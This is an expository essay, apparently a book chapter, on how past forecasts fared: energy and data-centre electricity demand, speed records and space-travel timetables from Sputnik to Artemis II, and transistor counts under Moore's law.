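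In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both regulated and promoted nuclear power, published a forecast of electricity demand. The Commission extrapolated past growth in electricity use, relied on judgement to set a rising nuclear share, and assumed that nuclear plants would become cheap. According to Craig and colleagues, it designed the forecast to sell nuclear plants. If demand was certain to keep rising, new power stations would be needed.

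Utilities ordered nuclear plants, often with government help such as a legal limit on their liability for accidents. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth in electricity use dropped to a few per cent a year. The plants did not become as cheap as the Commission had predicted, and new orders had disappeared by the 1980s. Salience cannot fully explain this forecast, because the Commission would have had reason to extrapolate electricity use even if nobody else had been watching it.

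### What broke the link with output

In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States, and the world price roughly quadrupled within months. It rose steeply again in 1979. Until then, many forecasters had treated energy use and economic output as almost the same trend. The connection is easiest to see as a product:

energy use = output × energy used per unit of output

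The second factor is called energy intensity. If it stays constant, energy use grows as fast as the economy. In the United States it fell by about 2% a year after 1973, so by 2000 the economy had more than doubled while energy use had risen by only about 30%.

High prices gave companies and households a reason to save energy, but intensity kept falling even after oil became cheap again in the mid-1980s. This was partly because a company that has redesigned its engines or insulated its factory doesn't reverse the work when fuel gets cheaper. Governments also set efficiency standards for cars and appliances, and engineers had discovered how much energy existing machines wasted. In the summer of 1974, physicists meeting at Princeton calculated how far common uses of energy fell short of the physical limits on efficiency, and found a great deal of room for improvement.

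Some forecasters did anticipate slower growth, by asking what people used energy for. In California's Sacramento Valley, households began to install air conditioning in the 1960s, and electricity demand surged. By the late 1970s, nearly every home had air conditioning. The California Energy Commission reasoned that these homes would not add much more demand, which helped it correctly forecast that electricity growth would slow. California's total electricity use for home air conditioning changed little between 1975 and 1999. The forecast could still have failed if people had built much larger houses or kept them much cooler.

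Amory Lovins, a physicist and environmental campaigner, applied this approach to the whole United States in 1976. He calculated how much energy efficient buildings, vehicles and factories would need, and described a "soft path" on which the country would use less energy and get more of it from renewable sources. His forecast of total energy use in 2000 was almost exactly right. In a later survey, nearly 200 energy experts graded fourteen energy studies from the period on a scale of A to E. Those who favoured economic growth and nuclear power gave Lovins an E for analysis, while those more concerned about the environment gave him an A minus.

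Lovins's success was partly luck. On his path, energy use was already falling by 2000, whereas actual use was rising by 1.7% a year in the 1990s, so the two lines were crossing. He also got the fuels wrong, expecting no nuclear power and about a quarter of energy from renewable sources, which actually supplied 7%. Among dozens of forecasts, the lowest was bound to look good if growth collapsed. Still, Lovins expected slow growth because people could get the same heat, light and transport from much less energy, and that reason was largely correct.

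### Forecasts that were too low

Energy forecasters have sometimes underestimated growth. The United States used 47 exajoules in 1960, and forecasters then typically expected about 63 exajoules by 1970, or growth of 3% a year. Actual use grew 4.4% a year and reached 72 exajoules. Hans Landsberg, who led the Resources for the Future study, found in a 1973 review that the forecasters had judged economic growth correctly and slightly overestimated population, but had underestimated how much energy each dollar of output would need.

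Landsberg's 1963 forecast was nearly right for 1980 because it was too low for the 1960s and too high for the 1970s, and the errors cancelled out by chance. Anyone who checked it only in 1980 would have thought the method worked, but by 2000 the forecast was 37% too high.

Official forecasters also tended to underestimate energy use after the oil shocks. *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption* (O'Neill and Desai, 2003) examined projections made from 1982 onwards by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency. Projections for ten to thirteen years ahead tended to be too low by only about 4%, because two larger errors largely offset each other. Ten or more years ahead, the agency overestimated economic output by more than 15% and underestimated energy intensity by more than 15%. O'Neill and Desai found no sign that the projections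 had improved since 1982.

The agency's projections since 1994 have mostly erred in the other direction. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) reports that 81% of them overestimated total energy use, with an average absolute error of 9.2%. They overestimated electricity sales 70.5% of the time and energy intensity 96% of the time. One reason is that the agency's main projection assumes current laws will stay unchanged, but legislators keep passing new ones, which tend to reduce energy intensity.

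These errors fit a pattern in which forecasters expected the next decade or two to resemble the last. American energy use grew by less than 3% a year in the 1950s, and the forecasts of 1960 were too low. It grew fastest in the 1960s, and the forecast of 1972 was much too high. It hardly grew between 1973 and 1982, and the projections that followed were too low again. Hudson and Jorgenson were an exception, since they expected rapid growth after several slow years. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil concluded that forecasters should stop giving exact long-range figures. *Energy Futures*, a review of his work in *Issues in Science and Technology*, found it hard to disagree.

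### Hall's argument about flying cars

The engineer J. Storrs Hall drew a different lesson from the 1970s in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), arguing that the old forecasters had extrapolated a sound trend and that society was wrong to abandon it later. He claimed that the useful energy available to civilisation had grown by about 7% a year for three centuries, and named this the Henry Adams curve. He attributed 3% to population growth, 2% to efficiency and 2% to energy use per person. In the 1970s, energy use per person in the United States stopped growing. Hall found that the technologies science fiction writers had promised but that failed to arrive, such as flying cars, were those that needed a lot of energy. He blamed regulation, above all of nuclear power, and a growing cultural hostility to energy use.

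Hall is right that the growth trend broke. Americans used about 380 gigajoules of energy each in 1973 and about 365 in 2000. Had use per person grown 2% a year, it would have reached about 640 in 2000.

The older trend is less well supported. Energy use per person did grow by about 2% a year between 1950 and 1973. But from 1650, when the colonies had about 50,000 settlers, the American population grew by about 2.4% a year. Subtracting this from the 2.9% growth in total energy use leaves about 0.5% a year per person. Growth was this slow because early Americans burned a lot of firewood, so energy use per person was already high. Counting only useful energy would make the long-run trend steeper, because fireplaces waste most of their heat. Even so, the 2% that Hall treats as normal for raw energy use per person looks more like the rate during the post-war boom.

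A shortage of energy is also a poor explanation for the missing flying cars. A small four-seat aeroplane travels about 14 miles on a gallon of fuel, much like a large pickup truck. Flying one 12,000 miles a year would take roughly 110 gigajoules, compared with about 75 for driving the same distance at 20 miles per gallon. The difference is less than a tenth of the energy the average American used in 2000. Aircraft that take off vertically need more fuel, but a small helicopter uses only somewhat more than the aeroplane.

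Flying cars did not arrive even when energy was cheap, which suggests that scarce energy was not the obstacle. Oil was cheap for most of the period from 1986 to 2000, and Americans bought bigger cars rather than aircraft. France kept building nuclear plants until they supplied about three-quarters of its electricity, and it has no flying cars either. American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Hall himself attributes much of this decline to lawsuits and regulation. Those alone could have stopped flying cars, as could the cost of training pilots, the noise and the danger of bad weather.

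His comparison of technologies has a similar problem. Machines that use a lot of energy also tend to be heavy, fast and dangerous, so they attract regulation and cost more to insure. A correlation between energy use and failure doesn't show which of these caused the failure. Cause and effect may also be reversed. Energy use per person may have stopped growing partly because nobody produced a popular new machine that needed much energy.

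### The internet and the coal it was supposed to burn

Forecasters next expected a surge in energy use from computers. In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills published "Dig more coal – the PCs are coming" in *Forbes*. Mills had estimated that the internet used about 8% of American electricity, and that computers and related equipment together used 13%. The article projected that half of the electric grid would power the digital economy within ten years. George W. Bush repeated the 8% figure in his 2000 presidential campaign.

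Koomey, one of the three reviewers of the forecasts for 2000, led a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that checked Mills's estimate. Internet traffic was growing spectacularly, but to convert it into electricity use, Mills had to multiply the number of devices by the power each one used. He assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, but measurements showed that a computer and monitor drew less than 200. After correcting this and other inputs, Koomey's group concluded that Mills had overestimated the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. In a more detailed study, the laboratory found that all office and network equipment used about 2% of the country's electricity, or 3% including telephone networks and the manufacture of the equipment.

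The forecast for the following decade failed too. Koomey estimated that data centres, which house the servers behind online services, used about 2% of American electricity in 2010. Most computing devices outside data centres had become more efficient as flat screens replaced cathode-ray tubes and laptops replaced desktops. Internet use had grown as the enthusiasts expected. The proxy error was assuming that each unit of computing would keep needing the same amount of power.

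The Environmental Protection Agency made a milder version of the same mistake in 2007, when it warned that data centres' electricity use could rise from an estimated 61 terawatt-hours (61 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2006 to more than 100 by 2011. The Berkeley laboratory later estimated that they had used only about 70 in 2014. Companies had moved work from half-idle servers in office basements to large, efficient facilities. Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that computing in the world's data centres had grown more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use had risen by only 6%.

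This success encouraged the opposite error. In 2016 the Berkeley laboratory expected American data centres to use about 73 terawatt-hours in 2020. The laboratory later calculated that they had passed that level in 2018.

### Data-centre forecasts since 2024

The processors in AI servers use far more power than ordinary ones and run close to full load for long periods. In a December 2024 report, the Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centres used 76 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2018 and 176 in 2023, when they accounted for 4.4% of the country's consumption. It projected that they would use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours in 2028. That range implies growth of 13% to 27% a year from 2023, compared with about 18% a year over the previous five years.

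In April 2025, the International Energy Agency forecast that electricity use by data centres worldwide would grow by nearly 15% a year, from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030. Its alternative cases for 2035 ranged from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours, depending on how quickly people adopt AI, how efficient the equipment becomes and whether grids can connect new sites.

The Berkeley group started from shipments of servers and chips rather than just extending a curve. It estimated how much power each type draws and how heavily each is used, then added the electricity for cooling. This resembles the method that worked for air conditioning in California, and it avoids Mills's mistake because the researchers can check the power of each device. What remains uncertain is how many chips companies will buy and how much computing each will do per unit of electricity.

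Utilities' forecasts deserve more suspicion. The consultancy Grid Strategies reported in November 2025 that American utilities and grid planners had raised their combined forecast of five-year growth in peak demand from 24 to 166 gigawatts in three years. It attributed about 90 gigawatts of the latest forecast to data centres and judged that share about 25 gigawatts too high, based on what market analysts expected the industry to build. Developers often apply to several utilities for the same project but build in only one location. In Texas, applications from large users had passed 200 gigawatts by late 2025, although the state's grid had never supplied more than about 86 at once. Many American utilities also earn a regulated return on what they invest, so, like the Atomic Energy Commission in 1962, they benefit when people believe demand will rise.

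After hardly changing for more than a decade, American electricity use rose by about 2% in 2024 and again in 2025, a total increase of roughly 160 terawatt-hours. Data centres would account for about 50 terawatt-hours of that on the Berkeley projection's low path and about 110 on its high path, so the national total is compatible with either. Their actual share is hard to determine because factories, air conditioning and electric vehicles account for some of the increase, and few companies publish meter readings for individual sites.

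In January 2026 the EIA forecast that American electricity use would grow by a further 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027, largely because of data centres. In the two decades before the 1973 embargo, it had grown by about 7% a year.

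## Speed and space travel: forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s

In the 1950s, the most conspicuous record in technology was speed. Test pilots passed the speed of sound in 1947 and doubled it a few years later, while engineers worked on rockets that would go more than ten times faster again. In 1953, members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which funded basic research for the US Air Force, drew a curve of the highest speeds people had reached and extended it into space. Around 1961, the rocket engineer and science fiction writer G. Harry Stine explained such curves in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*.

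### Joining the vehicles into one curve

The curve showed the year on one axis and the top speed on the other. Stine gave these points:

| Means of travel | Early speed | Later speed |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 4 mph walking, 30,000 BCE | 10 mph running |
| Horse | 30 mph, 2000 BCE | |
| Ship | near zero for rafts | 40 mph, 1800 |
| Train | 10 mph, 1830 | 128 mph, 1905 |
| Aeroplane | 30 mph, 1903 | twice the speed of sound, 1952 |
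| Rocket with a crew | | orbital speed, expected in 1961 |

Each new type of vehicle gained speed quickly at first, then levelled off near its practical limit. By then, a vehicle built on a different principle had overtaken it. Joining the steep parts of these speed curves gives an envelope, a single line that runs along the top of all the curves and keeps getting steeper.

By Stine's figures, the speed record doubled about every 17 years from 1905 to the late 1930s, then about every 10 years until 1952. To reach orbital speed, roughly 17,500 mph, by 1961, it had to double every two and a half years. This is faster than exponential growth, so Stine's line bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale. It still bent upwards when he also stretched out the recent years on the time axis, which can turn hyperbolic growth into a straight line.

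Some of the data points are doubtful. Nobody properly verified the train's 128 mph, and sailing ships in 1800 were far slower than 40 mph. The variable's meaning also changed, from a speed that anyone with a good horse could reach to one that a handful of test pilots had reached.

### What the curve got right

According to Stine, the Air Force officers used the curve in 1953 to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and, shortly afterwards, escape speed, the roughly 25,000 mph needed to leave Earth for good. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957, and its Luna 1 probe escaped Earth in January 1959. Stine expected a crew to reach orbital speed in 1961, and Yuri Gagarin did so that April.

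The Sputnik forecast is impressive, but Stine described it after the event, and the officers had drawn the curve to persuade others that the Air Force should act. They also knew that both superpowers were developing long-range missiles, which the curve did not show. A missile that can cross an ocean needs most of the speed of a satellite, and the Soviets launched Sputnik on such a missile. According to Michaud's *Reaching for the High Frontier* (1986), Wernher von Braun, who led the US Army's rocket team, believed that his team could have launched a satellite in 1956 if Washington had allowed it. The exact year therefore depended on a political decision.

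The forecast failed completely after 1961. Stine expected crews to reach escape speed very soon and "near-infinite speeds by 1982", possibly earlier. He admitted he had no idea how they would do it, but concluded from the curve that a major breakthrough must be coming. Physicists had known for half a century that nothing can travel faster than light, so this curve, like the 1960 population formula, was certain to fail before its final date.

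Stine warned against relying on a single curve and listed several others. Extended forward, they implied that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. The additional curves were not an independent check, because he extended all of them by assuming that a recent acceleration would continue.

### The speed record since 1969

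The human speed record is 24,816 mph, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed achieved by humans*. The crew of Apollo 10 set it on 26 May 1969 as they fell back to Earth from the Moon. They were travelling about 40% faster than Gagarin had eight years earlier, and no one has gone faster since.

NASA's Artemis II mission came close to the speed record in April 2026. Its four astronauts flew around the Moon and went 252,756 miles from Earth, farther than anyone before them, according to OPB's *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown* (2026). NASA put their top speed at 24,664 mph. Felton, in *Artemis II Was Expected To Break Several Records, But Afterwards*, attributes the missed record to a gentler path into the atmosphere, which NASA chose to protect the heat shield.

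The pilot, Victor Glover, says in NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* that the onboard screens showed Mach 38.89, or 38.89 times the speed of sound. The article converts this to 29,839 mph, which is higher than NASA's figure, but it uses the speed of sound in warm air at ground level. About fifty miles up, where the air is about −70°C, sound travels at around 635 mph, so Mach 38.89 is about 24,700 mph, which agrees with NASA's figure. Two months later, Ars Technica's *The fastest humans in the galaxy just got a spiffy patch* (2026) still listed the three Apollo 10 astronauts as the only people who had gone faster.

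Airliners stopped getting faster even earlier. The Boeing 707 cruised at up to about 600 mph when it entered service in 1958, and today's airliners fly at 550 to 600. Concorde carried passengers at about 1,350 mph from 1976 to 2003, but no airline replaced it with anything as fast.

Uncrewed spacecraft kept getting faster. The Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 mph in 2024 by falling towards the Sun. An envelope that includes such probes would still be rising, but it would no longer show how fast people can travel.

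### How Sputnik changed the forecasts

Before Sputnik, most people expected space travel to come much later, if at all. The editor who introduced Stine's essay listed several easily checked forecasts from the years after Sputnik.

| Forecast | Person in orbit | Space station | People on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. M. Levitt, planetarium director, soon after Sputnik | 1968 | 1980 | about 2000 |
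| *Look* magazine, early 1958 | 1970–80 | | 1990s |
| Stine, early 1958 | 1967 | 1970 | |
| *Look* magazine, January 1960 | by end of 1961 | 1970 | 1967–69 |
| Actual | 1961 | 1971 | 1969 |

For its 1960 forecast, *Look* pooled the opinions of scientists and other well-informed people. The forecast was remarkably good, especially as it appeared sixteen months before President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing. But by the early 1960s the boldest forecasts had done best, so caution would have looked like the main mistake to avoid to anyone who compared them.

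### Plans for a base on the Moon

The US Army had already planned a Moon base in 1959. Project Horizon would house up to twelve men there, and construction could begin as early as 1964, according to *The Province of All Mankind*. At a symposium co-hosted by the office that had drawn the speed curve, Air Force general Homer Boushey predicted an American base within ten years.

The aerospace company Lockheed produced a more detailed timetable in 1962. It wanted NASA contracts, according to the space historian David Portree, whose account appears in Triang Spacex Toys' *Spacex Moon Base and Lockheed concept illustration as origin*. Lockheed expected crews to fly around the Moon from late 1966 and to land for up to two days in 1968 and 1969. Stays would then lengthen to two weeks in 1970, three months in 1971 and six months in 1974. A permanent base would open in 1975, with large rovers and pressurised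 modules for living and working.

The early dates were reasonable. Apollo 8 orbited the Moon in December 1968, two years late, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. The rest of the timetable failed. The longest stay on the Moon lasted just over three days, and the last crew left in December 1972.

Lockheed had listed events that could end the programme at almost any stage. Early probes might find the Moon unsuitable, or the government might divert the money to "prosecution of a war" or to travel between the planets. Lockheed did not adjust its dates for any of these possibilities. A forecaster who thought that each of five successive stages had an 80% chance of winning approval should have given the final base only about a one-in-three chance of being approved, even before allowing for delays.

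### The 1969 route to Mars

Two months after Apollo 11, the Space Task Group, chaired by Vice President Spiro Agnew, offered President Nixon several options for NASA's future. Its report, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), recommended a crewed landing on Mars before the end of the century as a long-range goal. NASA had outlined a mission for as early as 1981. The most expensive option the group recommended included a mission in the mid-1980s, the next included one in 1986, and a third left the date open. Time reported that year that von Braun thought Americans could land in 1982 if they applied the same energy as they had to Apollo.

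The group believed that NASA had shown it could do the work, but NASA's annual spending had already fallen from a peak of almost $6 billion to about $4 billion, and the number of people working on its programmes had dropped from 420,000 to 190,000. A Mars flight in the mid-1980s would have required annual spending to rise to between $8 billion and $10 billion by 1980.

NASA spent about $5 billion in 1980, or about $2.2 billion in 1969 prices. That was within the $2–3 billion range of the group's lowest budget, under which NASA would have stopped flying astronauts once it had used up its Apollo equipment. No American went into space between July 1975 and April 1981.

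NASA's share of federal spending shows how unusual the 1960s were.

| Fiscal year | NASA's share | Plan or event |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1.2% | Lockheed plans a Moon base |
| 1966 | 4.4% | Peak |
| 1969 | 2.3% | Space Task Group proposes Mars |
| 1975 | 1.0% | Lockheed's permanent base due |
| 1981 | 0.8% | NASA's earliest Mars flight due |
| 1986 | 0.7% | Later Mars flight due |
| 2025 | 0.4% | |

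NASA's share of the federal budget grew by about 39% a year from 1962 to 1966. If it had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached 100% by about 1976. Few forecasters would have published that projection, yet they extrapolated achievements that the same growth in spending had made possible.

Some planners had also depended on that growth for their jobs. In 1962 von Braun's NASA centre in Alabama hired companies to study crewed flights past Mars in the 1970s. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the centre would face layoffs once its Moon rockets were ready unless NASA found another goal. Studies that offered several scenarios were not necessarily more cautious. Aerospace Projects Review (2022) describes a forecast with conservative, intermediate and ambitious versions, and even the conservative one has people travelling to Jupiter before 2000.

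### Flight rates promised for the Space Shuttle

Nixon approved neither the Moon base nor the Mars mission, but in January 1972 he approved the Space Shuttle, a partly reusable vehicle for carrying people and cargo into orbit. NASA justified it by forecasting frequent flights. It originally planned up to 60 a year, according to *Space Shuttle* (1991), an audit for the Senate by the General Accounting Office (GAO). The plan that GAO reviewed in 1973 contained 581 flights in all.

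Before the Challenger accident of January 1986, NASA had cut its planned maximum for the Shuttle to 24 flights a year. It then cut the maximum to 16, and by 1991 to 10. SpaceNews reported that the Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year. The Shuttle made 135 flights over thirty years, an average of 4.5 a year.

The forecast failed partly because preparing a Shuttle between flights took so long. After each flight, workers had to check its engines and about 24,000 heat-resistant tiles. In the years after the Challenger accident, preparation took about 160 days on average, and auditors calculated that four Shuttles could make only seven or eight flights a year unless NASA shortened that time.

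Fewer flights also made each flight more expensive. In 1976 NASA expected a flight to cost $50.3 million in 1992 dollars, but by 1991 the figure was $358.1 million, about seven times as much. The error came mostly from overestimating the number of flights, since the total annual cost was close to what the forecast implied. Sixty flights at the expected price would have cost $3.0 billion a year, and the eight flights of 1991 cost $2.9 billion. Most of the money went on staff and facilities that NASA needed however often the Shuttle flew.

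Other engineers had hoped for even lower prices. In 1970 Max Hunter of Lockheed proposed 95 flights a year at $350,000 each, or $7 per pound of cargo, according to *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a NASA history by T. A. Heppenheimer. A year earlier, an engineer named Clauser had suggested that an average citizen could afford a trip to the Moon within a decade.

### O'Neill's space colonies

Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, based his forecast of cities in space on an expected fall in launch prices. In *Physics Today* in September 1974, he proposed enormous cylinders that would rotate to simulate gravity for people living on the inner surface. He thought the first, for 10,000 people, could be ready by 1988. Colonies would then build larger ones, and by 2008 a single colony might house up to 20 million.

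O'Neill knew that launching a city from Earth would cost too much. The first colony would weigh about 500,000 tonnes, and he proposed to get 98% of that from the Moon, where launching a load into space takes about a twentieth of the energy. An electric launcher on the lunar surface would send rock to the building site. About 10,000 tonnes, mainly machinery and the hydrogen for making water, would still have to come from Earth. He later proposed that the colonists support themselves by building satellites to collect solar power and beam it to Earth.

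The plan still depended on the Shuttle or something cheaper. NASA designed the Shuttle to carry up to 29.5 tonnes into low orbit, so 10,000 tonnes would have needed about 340 flights. At 60 flights a year, the flights would have taken less than six years and cost about $17 billion in 1992 dollars. At the rate and price NASA achieved, they would have taken 75 years and cost about $120 billion, not counting the journey from low orbit to the colony.

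O'Neill's plan to use lunar material made one part of the forecast much easier to achieve, but the first machines still had to leave Earth. He also had no government willing to pay. In 1977 William Proxmire, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that approved NASA's budget, said he would not give the idea a penny.

### Physics, cost and politics

Physical limits best explain why the speed record stopped rising. Orbital speed is the fastest useful speed for travel on Earth, since it is enough to reach the other side of the planet in about 45 minutes, and anything much faster tends to leave the planet. For longer journeys, a rocket has to carry its own fuel. To gain a speed v with exhaust that leaves the engine at speed u, it must start out heavier than it finishes by a factor of

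e^(v/u)

The best hydrogen-oxygen engines have an exhaust speed of about 10,000 mph. A rocket that uses one to gain 25,000 mph must start out about 12 times as heavy as it finishes, and one that gains 100,000 mph, 22,000 times as heavy. To stay on the speed curve, rockets had to gain speed at an ever faster rate, but a rocket's starting weight rises exponentially with the speed it gains.

A better engine would have eased this limit. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission successfully tested nuclear rocket reactors in Nevada in the late 1960s and planned an engine with an exhaust speed of about 18,000 mph. With that engine, the factor of 22,000 for a gain of 100,000 mph would have dropped to about 250. The engine was due soon after 1975, but NASA had no approved mission that needed it, and the government cancelled it in 1973.

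Cost explains why airliners did not keep getting faster, and much of what went wrong with the Shuttle. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and its sonic boom kept it from flying supersonically over most land. J. Storrs Hall's argument that society abandoned machines that use a lot of energy only partly fits these cases, because airlines had a commercial reason to prefer slower aircraft.

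The Moon base and Mars forecasts failed mainly for political reasons. NASA had shown that it could land people on the Moon, and a base would have required much more engineering but no new physics. Congress had paid for Apollo largely to beat the Soviet Union. In 1968, officials in the government's Budget Bureau wrote that they saw little other reason to continue crewed flights after Apollo. The Space Task Group itself noted that public frustration over Soviet successes, which had helped win support in 1961 for the Moon landing, was gone.

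The race also changed what NASA built. Early advocates had wanted a reusable launcher first, then a space station, and only then trips to the Moon and Mars. Michaud argues that Kennedy's deadline led NASA to skip the first two steps, which got it to the Moon sooner but left it without the means to stay in space. When support fell, NASA had no cheap launcher that would have let it continue on a smaller budget.

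Charles Stross compares speed with computing, describing a steep rise followed by a plateau, but he does not distinguish between physical limits, cost and politics as causes. A physical limit like the one that stopped the speed record is likely to last, but a new launcher or a new rival can reverse a decline caused by cost or politics.

### The return of rapid growth in launches

Launches have started to grow again. The world launched more than 100 rockets into orbit in a typical year of the late 1960s, but only about 55 in 2005. The number recovered to 114 in 2020 and then grew about 23% a year to reach about 320 in 2025. SpaceX alone launched its partly reusable Falcon 9 rocket 165 times in 2025, almost three times the rate that NASA had promised for the Shuttle.

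The amount of cargo has grown too. About 120 of those Falcon 9 flights carried satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, typically about 16 tonnes per flight. Those flights alone put nearly 2,000 tonnes into orbit in a year. At that rate, launching O'Neill's 10,000 tonnes would take about five years.

In 1976, NASA forecast that the Shuttle would carry payloads for about $3,300 per kilogram in today's money. The Shuttle never reached that price, but half a century later SpaceX's Falcon 9 is close. SpaceX advertises a launch for roughly $70 million, or about $4,000 per kilogram when the first stage returns for reuse.

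So far, the added launches have carried satellites rather than people. Eight launches in 2025 had a crew, compared with eleven in 1985. Using the number of launches as a proxy for human expansion into space would therefore be a proxy error, even while the trend continued. The growth also depends heavily on one company's demand for its own satellites, which could level off once its network is large enough.

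Fortune (2026) reported that Artemis II was the first crewed flight to the Moon since 1972 and that NASA plans a landing on the Artemis IV mission in 2028. Lockheed's timetable had a permanent base opening in 1975.

### Recent dates for Mars

Forecasters have kept setting dates for reaching Mars. In the early 1960s, Science News forecast a landing before 2000 and reported that some optimists hoped for the late 1970s. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush set a target of 2019. In 2010 President Obama said astronauts could orbit the planet by the mid-2030s, about as far in the future as cautious forecasters had placed a landing almost fifty years earlier.

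Musk has given much earlier dates. In 2011 he said that SpaceX would put a person on Mars in ten years at best and fifteen to twenty at worst. In 2016 he aimed to send a crew in 2024, and in 2017 he added a plan for two cargo landings in 2022, though he called these dates aspirational. Neither the cargo nor the crew left. In December 2020 he was highly confident of a crewed landing in about 2026, and in September 2024 he expected the first crew to leave in 2028.

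Between 2016 and 2024, Musk's target date for sending a crew to Mars moved four years later. SpaceX had meanwhile become the world's busiest launch company, but its rapid progress in launching rockets did not make its dates for Mars reliable. A crewed Mars mission also needs refuelling in orbit, life support for a journey of years, and a way to land and take off again. In February 2026 Musk said SpaceX would concentrate on a city on the Moon first and begin one on Mars in about five to seven years.

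## Transistor counts: Moore's law and the forecasts built on it

Charles Stross argued that while people around 1950 watched speed records, the large gains were coming in computing. The best-known measure of those gains is the number of transistors, or tiny electronic switches, on a chip. That number has stayed close to one exponential curve for more than fifty years, which is hard to reconcile with the view that surges soon end.

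### What Moore plotted in 1965

Gordon Moore ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the chip over more of them, but a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. In a simple model, a chip costs C to make and a chip with n components works with probability e^(−n/m). The cost per working component is then

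C e^(n/m) / n

This is lowest when n equals m. As manufacturers learn to avoid defects, m rises, and the cheapest chip gets bigger.

In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. That number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for this to stop for at least ten years, which would take it to 65,000 by 1975. On his graph, the number rose from about 2⁶ to 2¹⁶.

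According to *1965*, a page from the Computer History Museum, Moore drew his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964. The earliest was a single transistor. Mollick (2006), who interviewed Moore for a history of the law, found that the latest was a product Fairchild had not yet released. Moore extended the line by ten years, while Vanston and Vanston's rule of thumb would have allowed about three.

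Moore also checked whether a chip with 65,000 components was possible. Manufacturers could already fit a quarter of a million components into a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. He considered heat and defects too, and concluded that building the chip would take engineering effort but no new science. G. Harry Stine extended his speed curve towards infinity without any such argument that the speeds were achievable.

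### The change to two years

By 1975 the most complex chips had about 65,000 times as many components as the single transistor of 1959. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided this growth into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. That left a factor of about 100, which he attributed to clever design that wasted less of the surface:

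20 × 32 × 100 = 64,000

Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer. However, designers had almost run out of wasted space, and he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have produced only about nine doublings in those sixteen years instead of sixteen. He therefore predicted that the count would be doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

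Moore was right about the new growth rate but wrong about when it would begin. Growth slowed almost at once, and the chips of the late 1970s had fewer components than he had forecast. Mollick explains that Moore was counting on a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, which failed because natural background radiation disturbed it.

The same failed technology had supplied the 1975 data point that appeared to confirm the original forecast. Moore's graph also had no chips from 1965 to 1968. He later explained that no product from those years had come close to what manufacturers could make. Leaving them out made sense because he was tracking the limit of production, but the trend then looked smoother than the history of actual chips.

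### Testing the rule on fifty years of chips

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, had 2,300 transistors in 1971. If the number doubles every two years, a chip in year t should have

N(t) = 2,300 × 2^((t − 1971)/2)

| Chip | Year | Two-year rule | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Pentium Pro | 1995 | 9.4 million | 5.5 million |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 2004 | 213 million | 125 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 109 billion | 80 billion |
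| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 218 billion | 208 billion |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 437 billion | 336 billion |

The H100, a processor for AI, came out 51 years after the 4004, which had 2,300 transistors. Doubling every two years would have meant 25.5 doublings, multiplying that number by about 47 million. The number actually rose by a factor of 35 million, or 25.05 doublings, so it doubled every 2.04 years on average. The two-year rule's prediction was 36% too high after 51 years, while Dupree and West's energy forecast was 95% too high after 28.

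The doubling time depends on what counts as a chip. The 4004 measured 12 square millimetres and the H100 measures 814, close to the largest that standard equipment can print. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only every 2.7 years, and the rest of the growth came from larger chips. The B200 and Rubin each join two large pieces of silicon. Live Science's *Science history* mentions a 2024 chip with 4 trillion transistors, which Cerebras makes from an entire silicon wafer. Using that chip as the endpoint shortens the doubling time to 1.7 years.

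People have also changed what they mean by Moore's law. Moore originally counted the components on whichever chip had the lowest cost per component. Later writers counted transistors on memory chips, then on processors, and sometimes measured computing speed instead. Mollick argues that these revisions made several different laws look like one accurate law. He found that the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months between the late 1970s and mid-1990s.

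### Roadmaps and self-fulfilment

In most technologies, engineers have to trade one improvement against another. A faster aircraft, for example, burns more fuel. But for decades, smaller transistors were also cheaper, faster and less power-hungry, so almost every customer wanted the next generation, and the sales paid for the factories that made it.

The industry also coordinated its plans. A new generation of chips needs new printing equipment, materials and design software at about the same time. Companies from several countries used the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) to set out what each part of the industry would have to achieve and when. More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition, according to *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002). Andrew Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in the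 work. Contributors used "red brick" for a requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet.

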